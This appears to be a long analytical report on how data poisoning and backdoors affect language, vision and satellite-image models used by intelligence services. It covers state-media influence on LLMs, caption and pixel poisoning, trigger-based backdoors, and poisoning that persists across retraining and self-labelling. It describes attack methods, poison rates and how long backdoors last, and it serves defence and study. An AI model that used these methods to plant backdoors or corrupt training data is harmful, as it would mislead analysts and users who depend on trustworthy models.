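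Planted documents make up a larger share of a collection when it contains few genuine ones on the same subject. With p planted documents and g genuine ones, the planted share is p/(p + g). Suppose that 50 websites copy a planted story that the three grey ships in a harbour belong to a fisheries agency. The planted share is 0.1 percent if the harbour is a famous naval base with 50,000 genuine pages about it, but 91 percent if it is a minor port with five. For the minor port, a search system that returns the ten closest pages could include at most five genuine ones.

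Data voids explain the pattern well, but they don't rule out grooming. An operator who publishes thousands of articles a day will fill many voids, whether or not anyone planned it. An operator can also create a void by inventing a story that nobody else has written about yet. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial. A network that succeeded only on obscure subjects would produce the same results they found, so their test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

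The 5 percent figure is more reassuring for the public than for an intelligence service. Ordinary users seldom ask about obscure laboratories, but intelligence analysts often do, and they also ask about minor ports, new military units and little-known companies. The people whom analysts study may be the main source of what the web contains on these subjects.

### State media in Chinese training data

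The strongest evidence that propaganda changes models concerns Chinese state media rather than the Pravda network. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models*. They started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping.

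In the first study, they compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl. They counted every sequence of five consecutive words in each document. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times that sequence i appears in two documents, the similarity between them is

Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The score is 1 when the two documents use the same sequences in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. The researchers counted 0.2 or more as a match, which allows for menus and adverts around the copied text. People who read matched pairs generally suspected copying.

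About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. The paper reports that the total was 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own website. A fairer comparison, which also counts copied Wikipedia text, lowers the ratio to 12.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. The rest were on other sites, presumably because people and companies had copied the official wording. A developer who blocked those government and news sites would therefore have missed most of the matching documents.

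Unlike CulturaX, the corpora behind commercial models are not public, so the second study used a version of the recitation test. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, gave commercial models the first ten words of each, and checked whether they produced something close to the other ten. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The developers had almost certainly trained the models on this wording, though not necessarily on copies from official sites.

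### What extra training did to Llama

The third study tested the effect of such text directly. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, whose training data contained very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, one on unscripted state-controlled news with similar subjects and dates, and one on random Chinese web pages. They then gave all three the same instruction tuning in English and asked them 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders and political system.

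GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 that had received only the instruction tuning, and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra training had made no difference, GPT-4o would have chosen the new version's answer about half the time. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it chose that version's answer almost 80 percent of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

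The other two versions also became more favourable, so some of the change came simply from training on Chinese text. But scripted news had the largest effect, even compared with other state-controlled news about similar events. The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese, and it spread to languages that share characters with Chinese, such as Japanese, and to some extent to English.

The 80 percent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. The scripted articles also came at the end of training, when new text tends to have more influence, and they may have been a large share of the Chinese political writing the model had seen. A company that mixes the same articles into trillions of tokens might see a much smaller effect. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1, but they say they don't know how closely the experiment resembles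 commercial training.

In Graf and colleagues' experiment with planted comments, instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models, but here the effect persisted. The main reason may be that the scripted articles came last and in concentrated form, though the English tuning may also have done little to change answers in Chinese.

### What commercial models answered in different languages

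Researchers outside the companies can't retrain a commercial model without state media, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of its influence. A model's answers in Chinese should draw more on Chinese text than its answers in English. If state media had influenced the model, its Chinese answers should therefore be more favorable to the Chinese government.

They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages and translated the answers. Nine research assistants then compared each pair without knowing which language each answer came from. For questions about China, the assistants found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8 percent, about what guessing would give. When a language model judged the answers, the results for four commercial models ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet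 to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with real users' questions.

The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in both English and the local language. The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers tended to favour its government. In countries with the freest press, the local-language answers differed little from the English ones or were slightly more critical.

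These models are old, but Waight and colleagues repeated the recitation test, the Chinese-English comparison and the 37-country study with the newest models available when the paper came out, and got similar results.

Only the Llama experiment shows that state media caused a change in answers, and it used small open models. The comparison of Chinese and English shows that a commercial model's answer depends on the language of the question, but it doesn't show why. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China without following a state script, or the developers may have tuned the model differently in the two languages. The 37-country result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, some of which might explain it.

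The researchers ruled out some alternative explanations. For example, the trend disappeared when they asked about the United States and China in the 37 languages, so the trend wasn't just a result of models being more polite in certain languages. They argue that influence through training data is the best single explanation for all six results. That seems right, although nobody yet knows how much of the difference in commercial models comes from state media.

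### How media control differs from planting

Waight and colleagues compare this process to data poisoning but think its effect on models has so far been unintentional. Chinese officials were scripting newspaper articles for domestic readers long before anyone trained a chatbot on them. Text that wasn't meant to change a model isn't poisoning, though it has the same effect on the training error as if it were.

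A government that controls its media can also remove what others write, whereas the man at the harbour can add a false caption but can't delete his neighbours' posts. In the formula for data voids, the government can therefore lower g as well as raise p. State outlets also tend to leave their articles free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access or go to court to stop AI companies from using their work.

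Russian law can make an entire language's text one-sided. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) point out in *TildeOpen LLM* that publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison in Russia. Russian pages about the war are therefore likely to give the state's view, even when their writers have no connection to any propaganda operation.

Bergmanis and colleagues trained a model for 34 European languages at Tilde, a Latvian company. They blocked websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text that remained. So they sorted that text into 200 topics and removed the topics with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents. They haven't tested whether it made the model less biased, and they acknowledge that the model may still produce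 Russian propaganda.

### A model that works in the target country's language

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, repeats the same wording, and uses a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country. Many intelligence targets fit this description. An intelligence service that needs a model for such a language can't simply do what Tilde did, because it wants the model to understand war and geopolitics.

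The Llama experiment is probably a better guide to such a service than to a commercial developer. A service would likely take a general open model that is weak in the language and train it further on local text, much as Waight and colleagues did. The service's own collection would correspond to the documents that came last in their experiment. If most of that collection comes from a controlled press, a few thousand articles could shift the model's answers even if nobody has tried to poison it.

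That isn't always harmful. Analysts want to know the official line, and a model that has learned its stock phrases will be better at translating them and noticing when they change. It becomes harmful when the model gives the official line as its own answer. If the navy's press office and every local paper say that the grey ships belong to a fisheries agency, a model trained on those papers may label them as fishery vessels without giving the source.

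A service also can't judge a model by the country it was made for. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four open models on ten disputed claims about Ukraine. The models were Google's Gemma 3 and three adaptations of it: Lapa and MamayLM for Ukrainian, and Saiga for Russian. Each model had to divide 100 percent between the factual position and the Russian narrative.

When the researchers asked in Russian for a careful analysis, Lapa gave the factual position an average of 50.5 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Saiga. On whether Ukraine has a Nazi regime, Lapa gave it 30 percent of the time and Saiga 95 percent. The researchers suggest that Lapa's developers used little political writing in training, so the model relied on what Gemma had learned from Russian sources. This explanation is a guess, because they didn't examine the training data.

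The percentages are unreliable. On one question, Gemma's written answer presented the evidence as favouring the factual position but gave that position 35 percent. When the researchers asked the same question more casually, it gave 75 percent. Ten claims are also too few to rank these models reliably. Still, the study shows that a model adapted for Ukrainian users can be susceptible to Russian narratives when users prompt it in Russian, as an analyst working on Russian sources might well do.

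A service can check its own model as Waight and colleagues did, by asking the same question in the local language and in English and comparing the answers. If the answers differ, the analyst would have reason to look at the sources. Matching answers would be less informative, because training on scripted Chinese news also shifted Llama's answers in English.

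## Can planted pictures mislead models that read photographs and satellite images?

An intelligence service might use one model to recognise military equipment in photographs and another to work out where a photograph was taken. Both learn from pictures labelled with, for example, a type of ship or a map position. Anyone who posts pictures can try to mislead these models by faking a scene, giving a real picture a false caption, date or place, or changing pixels too slightly for people to notice. The three methods teach a model different errors, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

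### Faked scenes

Suppose the man at the harbour uses an image generator to make a picture of three frigates at a berth that is actually empty. If the frigates look right, the picture does little harm to a model that recognises equipment, because the model still learns what a frigate looks like. It learns something false only if the ships themselves are wrong, for example if they carry missile launchers that the real class lacks. Such errors matter most for new equipment, because few genuine photographs of it exist. A model that works out where photographs were taken could learn a false view of the town if the generator invented the buildings behind the ships.

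Faked pictures could also teach a model a shortcut. Reese and colleagues found that models often pick up vulnerabilities from ordinary data, for example by always associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted backdoor. If most available pictures of a new frigate came from one image generator, a model might learn to identify the ship by the generator's typical lighting instead of the ship's shape. This is conjecture, since the main poisoning experiments changed labels or pixels rather than whole scenes.

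AI-made pictures of a shot-down Israeli F-35 spread on social media during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, and many people shared them as real. Nobody seems to have shown publicly that these pictures entered a training dataset, but a crawler could easily have saved them. It could also have saved them from the articles that debunked them, which tend to reprint the picture next to the false claim.

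### False places and captions

An operator can attach a false location to a photograph without editing the image. Place-finding models commonly divide the map into cells and estimate the probability that a photograph comes from each one. In training, the error for a photograph is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the labelled cell. If 100 photographs look alike and 60 of them carry the same false location, the total error is lowest when the model gives the false cell a probability of 60 percent. Sixty photographs are not many for an organised operator, and the people behind Turkey's manufactured Twitter trends faked location tags in bulk.

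A false date on an image would teach the wrong pattern to a model that learns how busy a port is from month to month, but it has no effect on a model that only recognises ships.

In the classic experiment on false captions, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) picked a photograph and a wrong label, such as "basketball", and added copies of the photograph to the training data with captions about basketball. They used the same type of caption-matching model as the later test with pictures on expired domains.

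The captions had to vary to make the model misread the picture. Training can reduce the model's error on a mismatched pair by moving the picture's list of numbers towards the caption's, or the caption's towards the picture's, but only the first has this effect. When one picture comes with many different captions, changing the picture's list is easier than changing all the captions' lists.

Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models to measure how often this worked. With three planted pairs among 3 million, the model had a 40 percent chance of giving the photograph the chosen wrong label out of 1,000 possible labels. With 15 planted pairs in a dataset of 15 million, the attack worked 20 percent of the time.

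They also planted a backdoor by adding a small checkerboard square to many different pictures and giving them all captions that named the same kind of object. With 300 such pictures among 3 million (0.01 percent), the model labeled other pictures with the square as that object about half the time. Two pictures with the square had a similarity of 0.78, compared with typically 0.1 for two ordinary pictures. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall measurably.

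Unlike the attack on a single photograph, this one works on new pictures. But the square was always in the same corner, in both training and testing, whereas a symbol painted on a ship would appear at different sizes and angles, and under different light.

The result also depended on how the researchers used the finished model. Some services would use it directly to choose the caption that best fits a picture. Others would train a small classifier on top of it, using pictures they had labelled themselves. Carlini and Terzis found that the backdoor sometimes worked with the first method but not the second. The attack on a single photograph either worked with both methods or failed with both, so a service can't count on its own classifier to remove the poison.

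Newer models answer questions about pictures in ordinary language. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) describes a backdoor triggered by a conflict between picture and text. The researchers recoloured or replaced objects in pictures so that the accompanying text no longer matched, then trained models on the mismatched pairs. The models behaved normally when the picture and the text agreed. An analyst might accidentally trigger such a backdoor by asking about a grey ship when the picture shows a white one.

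### Changing a whole category

To mislead a recognition model about frigates in general, an attacker has to change what it learns about the whole category. The best-known measurements come from image generators, which draw pictures from a description. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) points out that even a huge dataset contains few pictures of any one thing. In a dataset of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92 percent of the concepts checked each appeared in less than 0.04 percent of the captions, or fewer than about 240,000.

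The first test used plain false captions, such as pictures of cats described as dogs. One model was trained from scratch on a million image-caption pairs, with an average of 2,260 genuine pictures related to each target. Adding 500 mislabelled pictures made it draw the wrong thing 77 percent of the time, according to an automatic classifier, and adding 1,000 raised that to 92 percent.

The researchers then updated three finished models, already trained on an average of 986,000 related pictures per target, with 100,000 new pairs. With 750 mislabelled pictures in the update, the success rate was 85 percent, and with 1,000 it was more than 90 percent, so the earlier clean training gave little protection. An agency that fine-tunes a bought model on its own collection is in a similar position, although 1,000 pictures of one subject would make up 1 percent of such an update and might stand out.

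Nightshade itself is a way of getting this effect without a visible mismatch. It starts with a genuine picture x of a dog and a picture a of a cat, and searches for a small change δ that minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖²

while keeping the visible difference below a limit. F is the part of the model that turns a picture into numbers. A person sees a dog with a caption about a dog, but the model receives numbers that resemble a cat's.

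About 100 of these pictures were usually enough, and on average the attack needed two planted pictures for every 100 genuine ones related to the target. With 100 planted pictures, the model failed 85 percent of the time on the target and 76 percent of the time on the concepts closest to it, so poisoning "dog" also damaged its results for "puppy". A model poisoned with 500 pictures still failed 84 percent of the time after training on another 200,000 clean ones.

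An intelligence service mostly wants models that read pictures, though, rather than generators that draw them. Tests by Shan and colleagues suggest that the pixel changes may not work on models that read pictures. They ran the planted pictures through a filter that checks whether a caption fits its picture, using the same type of matching model that Carlini and Terzis poisoned. The filter caught 89 percent of the plain false captions but only 47 percent of the Nightshade pictures. The researchers think the changes hardly affected the matching model, which presumably still matched the picture of a dog to the caption "dog". A recognition tool built on a matching model might therefore learn correctly from Nightshade pictures, and an attacker would have to design changes for that kind of model.

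The filter is more useful against false captions, but it also rejected 10 percent of the clean pairs. In a corpus of 100 million pairs with 1,000 false ones, it would remove 890 of the false pairs and 10 million clean ones. Developers often accept this loss because many of the rejected captions are poor.

A harder problem is that the filter can only catch a mistake if it can distinguish what a picture shows from what it is said to show. It easily distinguishes a cat from a dog, but it may confuse a frigate with a large fisheries patrol ship, and it is unlikely to detect that a picture of one concrete quay is being presented as another.

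### Removing the pixel changes

Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as an app for artists who don't want AI companies to train on their work, and it had 250,000 downloads in five days. A service that collects pictures from the web may therefore pick up altered ones even if nobody is targeting it.

Other researchers have found ways to detect and remove the changes. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) flagged 99.98 percent of Nightshade pictures and no clean ones. Its network reconstructs only the pattern added to a picture. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the system then flags the picture if the amount of information in the pattern exceeds a threshold. Subtracting the pattern from the picture gives a cleaned version. The method works because the changes are more regular than the pictures they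 are hidden in.

LightShed learns from publicly available examples of altered pictures, as the University of Cambridge notes, and anyone can produce such examples with the Nightshade app. This is a weakness because an intelligence service's opponent would not publish its tool, so the 99.98 percent shows only what is possible against a known method.

A cruder approach doesn't need examples. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) simply told ordinary image-editing models to remove noise from altered pictures. This defeated all six protection schemes they tried and beat LightShed on one of them, Mist. They did not test Nightshade.

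In one study, trimming 0.7 percent from a picture destroyed one of the watermarks tested. A watermark isn't poison, but the result suggests that the resizing and compression platforms routinely apply would also weaken some pixel changes used for poisoning.

Generative models clean a picture by redrawing it, which is a particular drawback for intelligence work. Pleimling and colleagues warn that stronger settings can alter features such as a person's face. An intelligence service would not want an aerial or a hull number redrawn, so it might do better to discard a suspicious picture than to repair it.

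### A test with military vehicles

*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to an intelligence service's equipment-recognition model. The team, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks from public online sources and used them to fine-tune two versions of YOLO, a popular program that finds and names objects in pictures.

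The researchers planted a backdoor by blending a small patch into some of the training pictures and relabelling the objects in them as military trucks. The attack succeeded if the model later mistook another object for a truck when the patch was present. The table shows the range over nine patch sizes. The score on clean pictures is F1, which falls when the model misses objects or mislabels them.

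| Pictures poisoned | YOLOv3: score on clean pictures | YOLOv3: attack success | YOLOv10: score on clean pictures | YOLOv10: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | – | 94.9% | – |
| 20% | Not tested | Not tested | 87.9–92.2% | 5.2–10.0% |
| 30% | 77.4–86.0% | 17.3–28.9% | 79.9–86.1% | 17.3–39.4% |
| 40% | 62.0–75.1% | 35.0–52.2% | 64.6–76.7% | 37.1–49.5% |

The attack worked badly. At 30 percent, the models became noticeably worse on clean pictures, so ordinary testing would probably have revealed a problem. The models also called many objects trucks without the patch, often as frequently as with it. They had apparently learned from the wrong labels in general, and it isn't clear how much the patch contributed.

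Twenty percent is a large share, but in a dataset this small it is fewer than 300 pictures. Carlini and Terzis planted 300 in a dataset about 2,000 times larger, and their backdoor worked half the time. The poison rate alone evidently doesn't determine whether an attack works. The two studies used different kinds of model and training, and an object detector has to find an object as well as name it. *BadDet+* (2026) also reports that earlier attacks on object detectors failed in some cases even after the researchers greatly increased the poison rate.

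Liezenga and colleagues assumed that the attacker could change the labels, so the attack would be even harder for someone who can only post pictures. In a service that labels its own pictures, a specialist would label a tank as a tank even if it had a coloured patch on it, and the model would learn that the patch doesn't matter.

The researchers also built a patch detector, a network trained to compress and rebuild everyday photographs. It rebuilds strange patches poorly, so a large error in one small area suggests tampering. Given one poisoned and one clean picture of military vehicles, it would rank the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94 percent of the time. But it detects only patches, so it would not flag a genuine picture with a false caption.

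### Satellite and radar images

Agencies get much of their overhead imagery from their own satellites or from companies under contract. Someone posting on the web can't alter those pictures, so they are the best-protected part of an agency's training data. *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025), a poster at a conference on monitoring the nuclear test ban, still lists data poisoning among four threats to AI analysis of satellite images for arms control.

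Most experiments on such images assume the attacker has access to the training process. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi, 2022) reports that the first backdoor study on satellite images used an easily noticed white square as its trigger. Dräger and colleagues hid their own trigger by separating images into coarse shapes and fine detail, then mixing only the coarse part of a second image into the satellite image, which looked almost unchanged. On four public datasets, the trigger misled models that classify whole scenes and models that label every pixel, but the researchers had also changed the training labels.

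More recent work covers object detection. In *OOBA*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) shift the boxes that mark objects in overhead training pictures, so that the trained model puts an object in the wrong place when a picture contains the trigger. They also change the objects' labels so that the model misnames them. Again, someone who posts a picture of a harbour cannot control the boxes that an agency's staff later draw on it.

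A planted pattern can pass for noise in a radar image because these images are naturally covered in speckle, a grainy noise that multiplies the brightness of each point instead of adding to it. In *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in a system where several organisations train one model together. The organisations share changes to the model's parameters but keep their radar images private, so no central operator can inspect the images for tampering. The attacker controls at least one of the organisations, including its labels. In a group of allied services, the attacker would be a disloyal or compromised partner rather than a stranger on the web.

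The people under observation can also change what a satellite photographs. Reese and colleagues' programme built models with triggers that look like part of the scene. One trigger lay in the middle of a roundabout, where it could have passed for public art. A navy could paint such a shape on a quay for satellites to photograph, but it would work only if the model had already learned to connect it with a wrong answer. If the agency took and labelled the training pictures itself, the navy has no easy way to teach the model that connection, although decoy ships might fool the people labelling the pictures.

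Outside data can still reach these models through pretraining. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) describes models that learn from a huge collection of images and other geographic data from around the world before users adapt them to their own tasks. An agency can adapt one without revealing what it is looking for, but it may not know where all the pretraining data came from. If a developer takes labels from a map that volunteers edit, an outsider can also corrupt the training data by relabeling a building on the map, without altering any picture of it.

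Ground-level photographs are much more exposed to planting than satellite images. A satellite rarely shows the side of a vehicle or the markings on a hull, so a service that wants to recognise them needs pictures from soldiers, journalists and enthusiasts. Liezenga and colleagues write that military developers are adopting public datasets and pretrained models because working without them takes too long or is impossible.

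A service has good ways to check the caption of any one photograph. It can compare the quay with satellite images, the shadows with the stated time of day, and the three grey ships with what its own satellites recorded that week. Few services could do this for every picture in a large training set, and the checks are weakest where the service has no imagery of its own for the place and date in the caption.

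## What changes when a model is retrained again and again on what it collects?

Most of the experiments described so far trained a model once. An intelligence service that watches a harbour has to keep updating its model, because ships, slang and commanders change. In a largely automated pipeline, the current model helps to prepare the data for the next one by picking out relevant posts and perhaps labelling them too. If Mₜ is the model in month t and Cₜ is that month's collection, then

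Mₜ₊₁ = Train(the part of Cₜ that Mₜ selects, with the labels Mₜ gives it, plus any older data the service kept)

A mistake by one model can become training data for the next. The public evidence on this comes from malware detectors, news classifiers and small image models.

### Three ways to retrain

The simplest design keeps everything and trains a new model on the full archive each time. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, describe its training set as

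Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + m new items that people labelled + k new items that the previous model labelled

Another option is a sliding window, where the service trains only on, say, the last six months of data. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, measured how the window's length affects accuracy, using 191,939 headlines that the American news site HuffPost published over 71 months. Each month, they trained a model on recent headlines and had it sort the next month's into 41 categories. For world news, accuracy was 59 percent with a one-month window but 26 percent with a twelve-month one, because the news had changed. For travel, the longer window raised accuracy from 52 to 62 percent. A service following a crisis would probably want a short window, while one learning to recognise ship types would do better with a long one.

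A service can also continue from the last model and train it only on new data. This is cheap, and it may be the only choice if the older data is gone, as in the setting that *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, write such an update as choosing the parameters w that minimise

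(average error on the new data) + ½‖w − wₜ₋₁‖²

where wₜ₋₁ are the previous model's parameters. The second term keeps the new model close to the old one, so that it doesn't forget what it learned earlier. In the full version, a matrix lets some parameters move more freely than others.

### What one month of planting leaves behind

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the difference. A service collects 5,000 genuine posts a month about one harbour, and in the first month a navy gets 250 planted posts into the collection. Those 250 posts would be a negligible share of the 2 billion items in a monthly release of Common Crawl, but they make up 4.8 percent of the 5,250 posts about the harbour. The navy then stops planting posts. The table shows the planted share of the service's training data in later months.

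| Month | Full archive | Six-month window | Continuing on new data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

After a year or two the archive has grown and looks fairly safe, but all 250 planted posts are still in it, and every new model trains on them. This matters if the navy planted a backdoor, because a backdoor's success depends more on the number of planted documents than on their share. Souly and colleagues found this both in pretraining and when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning is closer to what a service would do with its own collection. A growing archive should protect better against an attempt to change the model's estimate of public mood, since that depends on the proportion of friendly posts.

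The six-month window is clean from month seven if people label the data. If the models label it, the planted posts may have led the month-six model to mislabel some genuine ones, and those labels stay in the window for another five months. Models trained on them can then repeat the error when they label new posts.

In the last column, the planted posts leave the training data after one month, but their effect on the parameters may remain. Souly and colleagues tested this on a half-trained language model with 6.9 billion parameters. They gave it a backdoor that made it switch from English to German after a trigger, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly and unevenly. They had planted it in three slightly different ways, all of which worked almost perfectly at first. One version faded faster than another at the start but was the stronger of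 the two after 3,000 steps, and three versions are too few to explain why.

An attacker might also design a backdoor to survive later updates. *BadGCL* (2026) formulates this as a mathematical problem for models that learn from graphs, or networks of linked items. The attacker can poison data only in an early period, and the backdoor has to survive the clean updates that follow. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) finds that persistence varies with the attack and the setting, so a service can't assume that a few months of clean data will repair its model.

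### A few bad months or a steady campaign

Hu and Duan's theory suggests that a service that trains each new model from its last one can recover from occasional poisoning but may not recover from a steady campaign. If an attacker poisons K out of T training rounds and the service uses Hu and Duan's detection method, the upper limit on the remaining error is proportional to K²/T. With monthly retraining, six poisoned months in three years would allow four times as much error as three poisoned months. The limit falls towards zero as clean months accumulate.

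If the attacker poisons a constant fraction of the rounds and shifts the data in a consistent direction, no method of this type can guarantee recovery, although the attack may still fail. The planted shift is statistically indistinguishable from a real change. For example, posts might claim every month that the three grey ships now belong to a fisheries agency. The navy might have planted the posts, or it might really have transferred the ships, and the posts alone aren't enough to tell which.

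Hu and Duan also tested their detection method on two image datasets. They split each into 100 rounds and poisoned ten at random. The method, which looks for sudden jumps between successive changes in the model's parameters, found all the attacks. On one of the datasets, the model's accuracy stayed "deceptively stable", so a service that watched only accuracy scores could have missed them. The method discards the last two updates whenever it raises an alarm. Real events can also change the data suddenly, so an intelligence service that retrains monthly might lose the two months in which a crisis began.

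In the same tests, a system that mixed stored clean examples into each round of retraining resisted occasional attacks better than one that didn't. But when poisoning was frequent, it did much worse than the systems that limited how much their parameters could change.

The timing of the planted items matters too. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied simple classifiers that update after every example. The size of each update depends on a learning rate, which developers often reduce over time. If the rate fell quickly, the most damaging attacks came at the start, when each example still had a large influence. If it stayed constant or fell slowly and only the final model mattered, they came at the end. But an intelligence service uses its model continuously, and under continuous use, attacks at the start or spread throughout the data usually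 did more damage. A navy trying to mislead the service during one particular week would be closer to the case where only the final model matters.

### When the model labels its own data

Labelling is usually the expensive part of a pipeline. Security companies face about 560,000 new malware samples a day, according to a figure cited in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026), and no team of people could examine them all. One solution is to have the model predict a label for each new item and keep its high-confidence predictions. The next round of training treats these predictions as correct.

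A model retrained on its own labels can fail without any attacker. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes DroidEvolver, a detector of malicious Android apps that labelled its own data after its initial training. When a later study tested it with a realistic ratio of harmless to malicious apps, its performance suddenly collapsed. Its wrong labels had become training data, which made similar errors more likely, an effect known as self-poisoning.

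Alam and colleagues also found that their models were less confident about malicious apps than about harmless ones, because malware changes faster. A single confidence threshold would therefore exclude a larger share of the malware from the retraining data. The team set separate thresholds and kept the original human-labelled data in every round, and their system did better than other self-labelling methods on five datasets. Intelligence work probably has the same problem, because the people under observation have a strong reason to change their behaviour. An automatic threshold may discard the posts that show something new.

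*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) showed how an attacker could exploit self-labelling by planting only unlabelled pictures. Earlier attacks on labelled data needed either control of the labels or a fairly large number of altered pictures. Carlini's planted pictures formed a gradual sequence from one the model would label correctly, such as a bird, to a target picture of something else. The model first learned to label the bird, then gave the same label to the planted picture most like it, and so on along the sequence until it labelled the target a bird too.

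The attack succeeded in 67 percent of trials across three datasets and three training methods when planted pictures made up 0.1 percent of the unlabelled data, and in 91 percent when they made up 0.5 percent. The models' overall accuracy did not change. More accurate training methods were also easier to poison, apparently because they learn more from unlabelled data, so better methods may not solve the problem. Labelling more examples by hand often helped, but the most accurate method remained vulnerable even with 4,000 labelled pictures.

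Carlini then tried the attack on a model that had already trained on the first half of the unlabelled data, with the planted pictures hidden in the second half. This resembles what an intelligence service does when it continues training its last model. The attack worked faster because the attacker could use the earlier model's parameters to find a shorter route to the target. An outsider wouldn't normally have those parameters, unless the service had started from a public model and changed it little.

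The planted pictures were crude blends of two images, and a person would have noticed many of them. Carlini got similar results with more natural-looking pictures, but every trial used small images and a single exact target. Nobody seems to have tested whether a sequence of posts could change a language model's label in the same way, for example by starting with posts that plainly describe a fishing boat and ending with one about a frigate.

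### A malware pipeline under attack

Dolejš and colleagues studied an attacker with less knowledge, who couldn't see the company's detector and so trained a stand-in on public data. The stand-in caught 77 percent of malicious files, compared with 95 percent for the real detector. The attacker then added harmless-looking parts to malicious files until the stand-in classified some of them as safe, and put the altered files into the company's incoming data.

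With 2.85 percent of the training data poisoned and mislabelled as safe, the share of malicious files that the detector caught fell from 94.7 to 86.0 percent. False alarms also fell, from 3.2 to 0.9 percent, and the detector ranked malicious files above safe ones about as well as before. The poisoning had mainly made it flag fewer files, both malicious and safe, so a company with trustworthy test data could probably have recovered much of the loss by lowering the threshold for an alarm.

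The planted files did no harm when they were labelled correctly, so the attack depends on the pipeline mislabelling them. In the experiment, this mislabelling was assumed. The files with the smallest alterations did the most damage, but they were also the least likely to be mislabelled, because those alterations changed the stand-in's verdict for only 2.9 percent of files, compared with 50.8 percent for the largest alterations.

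Dolejš and colleagues studied only one round of retraining and name repeated poisoning as future work. Their study is still useful for intelligence purposes because it separates two things an attacker needs. A planted post has to enter the training data, and if the label matters, the pipeline also has to mislabel it.

### When selection compounds

A model's selection can also change the planted share without any wrong labels. To return to the invented harbour, suppose that the model keeps 90 percent of planted posts but only 60 percent of genuine ones, perhaps because the planted posts are tidier and name the harbour more clearly. That multiplies the odds of planted to genuine posts by 1.5. The odds start at 250 to 5,000, or 0.05, and after t rounds of selection they are

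0.05 × 1.5ᵗ

The planted share rises from 4.8 percent to 7.0 percent after one round and 10.1 percent after two. By the eighth round, it is more than half.

This growth depends on each round starting with the mix that the previous round produced. If the service instead collects fresh posts each month and 4.8 percent of them are planted, the model raises the planted share to 7.0 percent each month and no higher. The share compounds only if the model's selection affects later collection. For instance, the service might follow more of the accounts whose posts its model kept, or take new search terms from them. Many collection systems plausibly do something like this, but there is no public data on how strong the effect is.

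The selection can also work against the planter. If the model keeps planted posts half as often as genuine ones, the planted share falls, by the same arithmetic, from 4.8 to 2.4 and then 1.2 percent. A model trained on clean data may well do this at first, because it tends to assign low confidence to posts that contradict what it has learned. The planter therefore has to write posts that the current model readily accepts, which is easier with friendly comments about the navy than with a claim that a frigate is a fishing boat.

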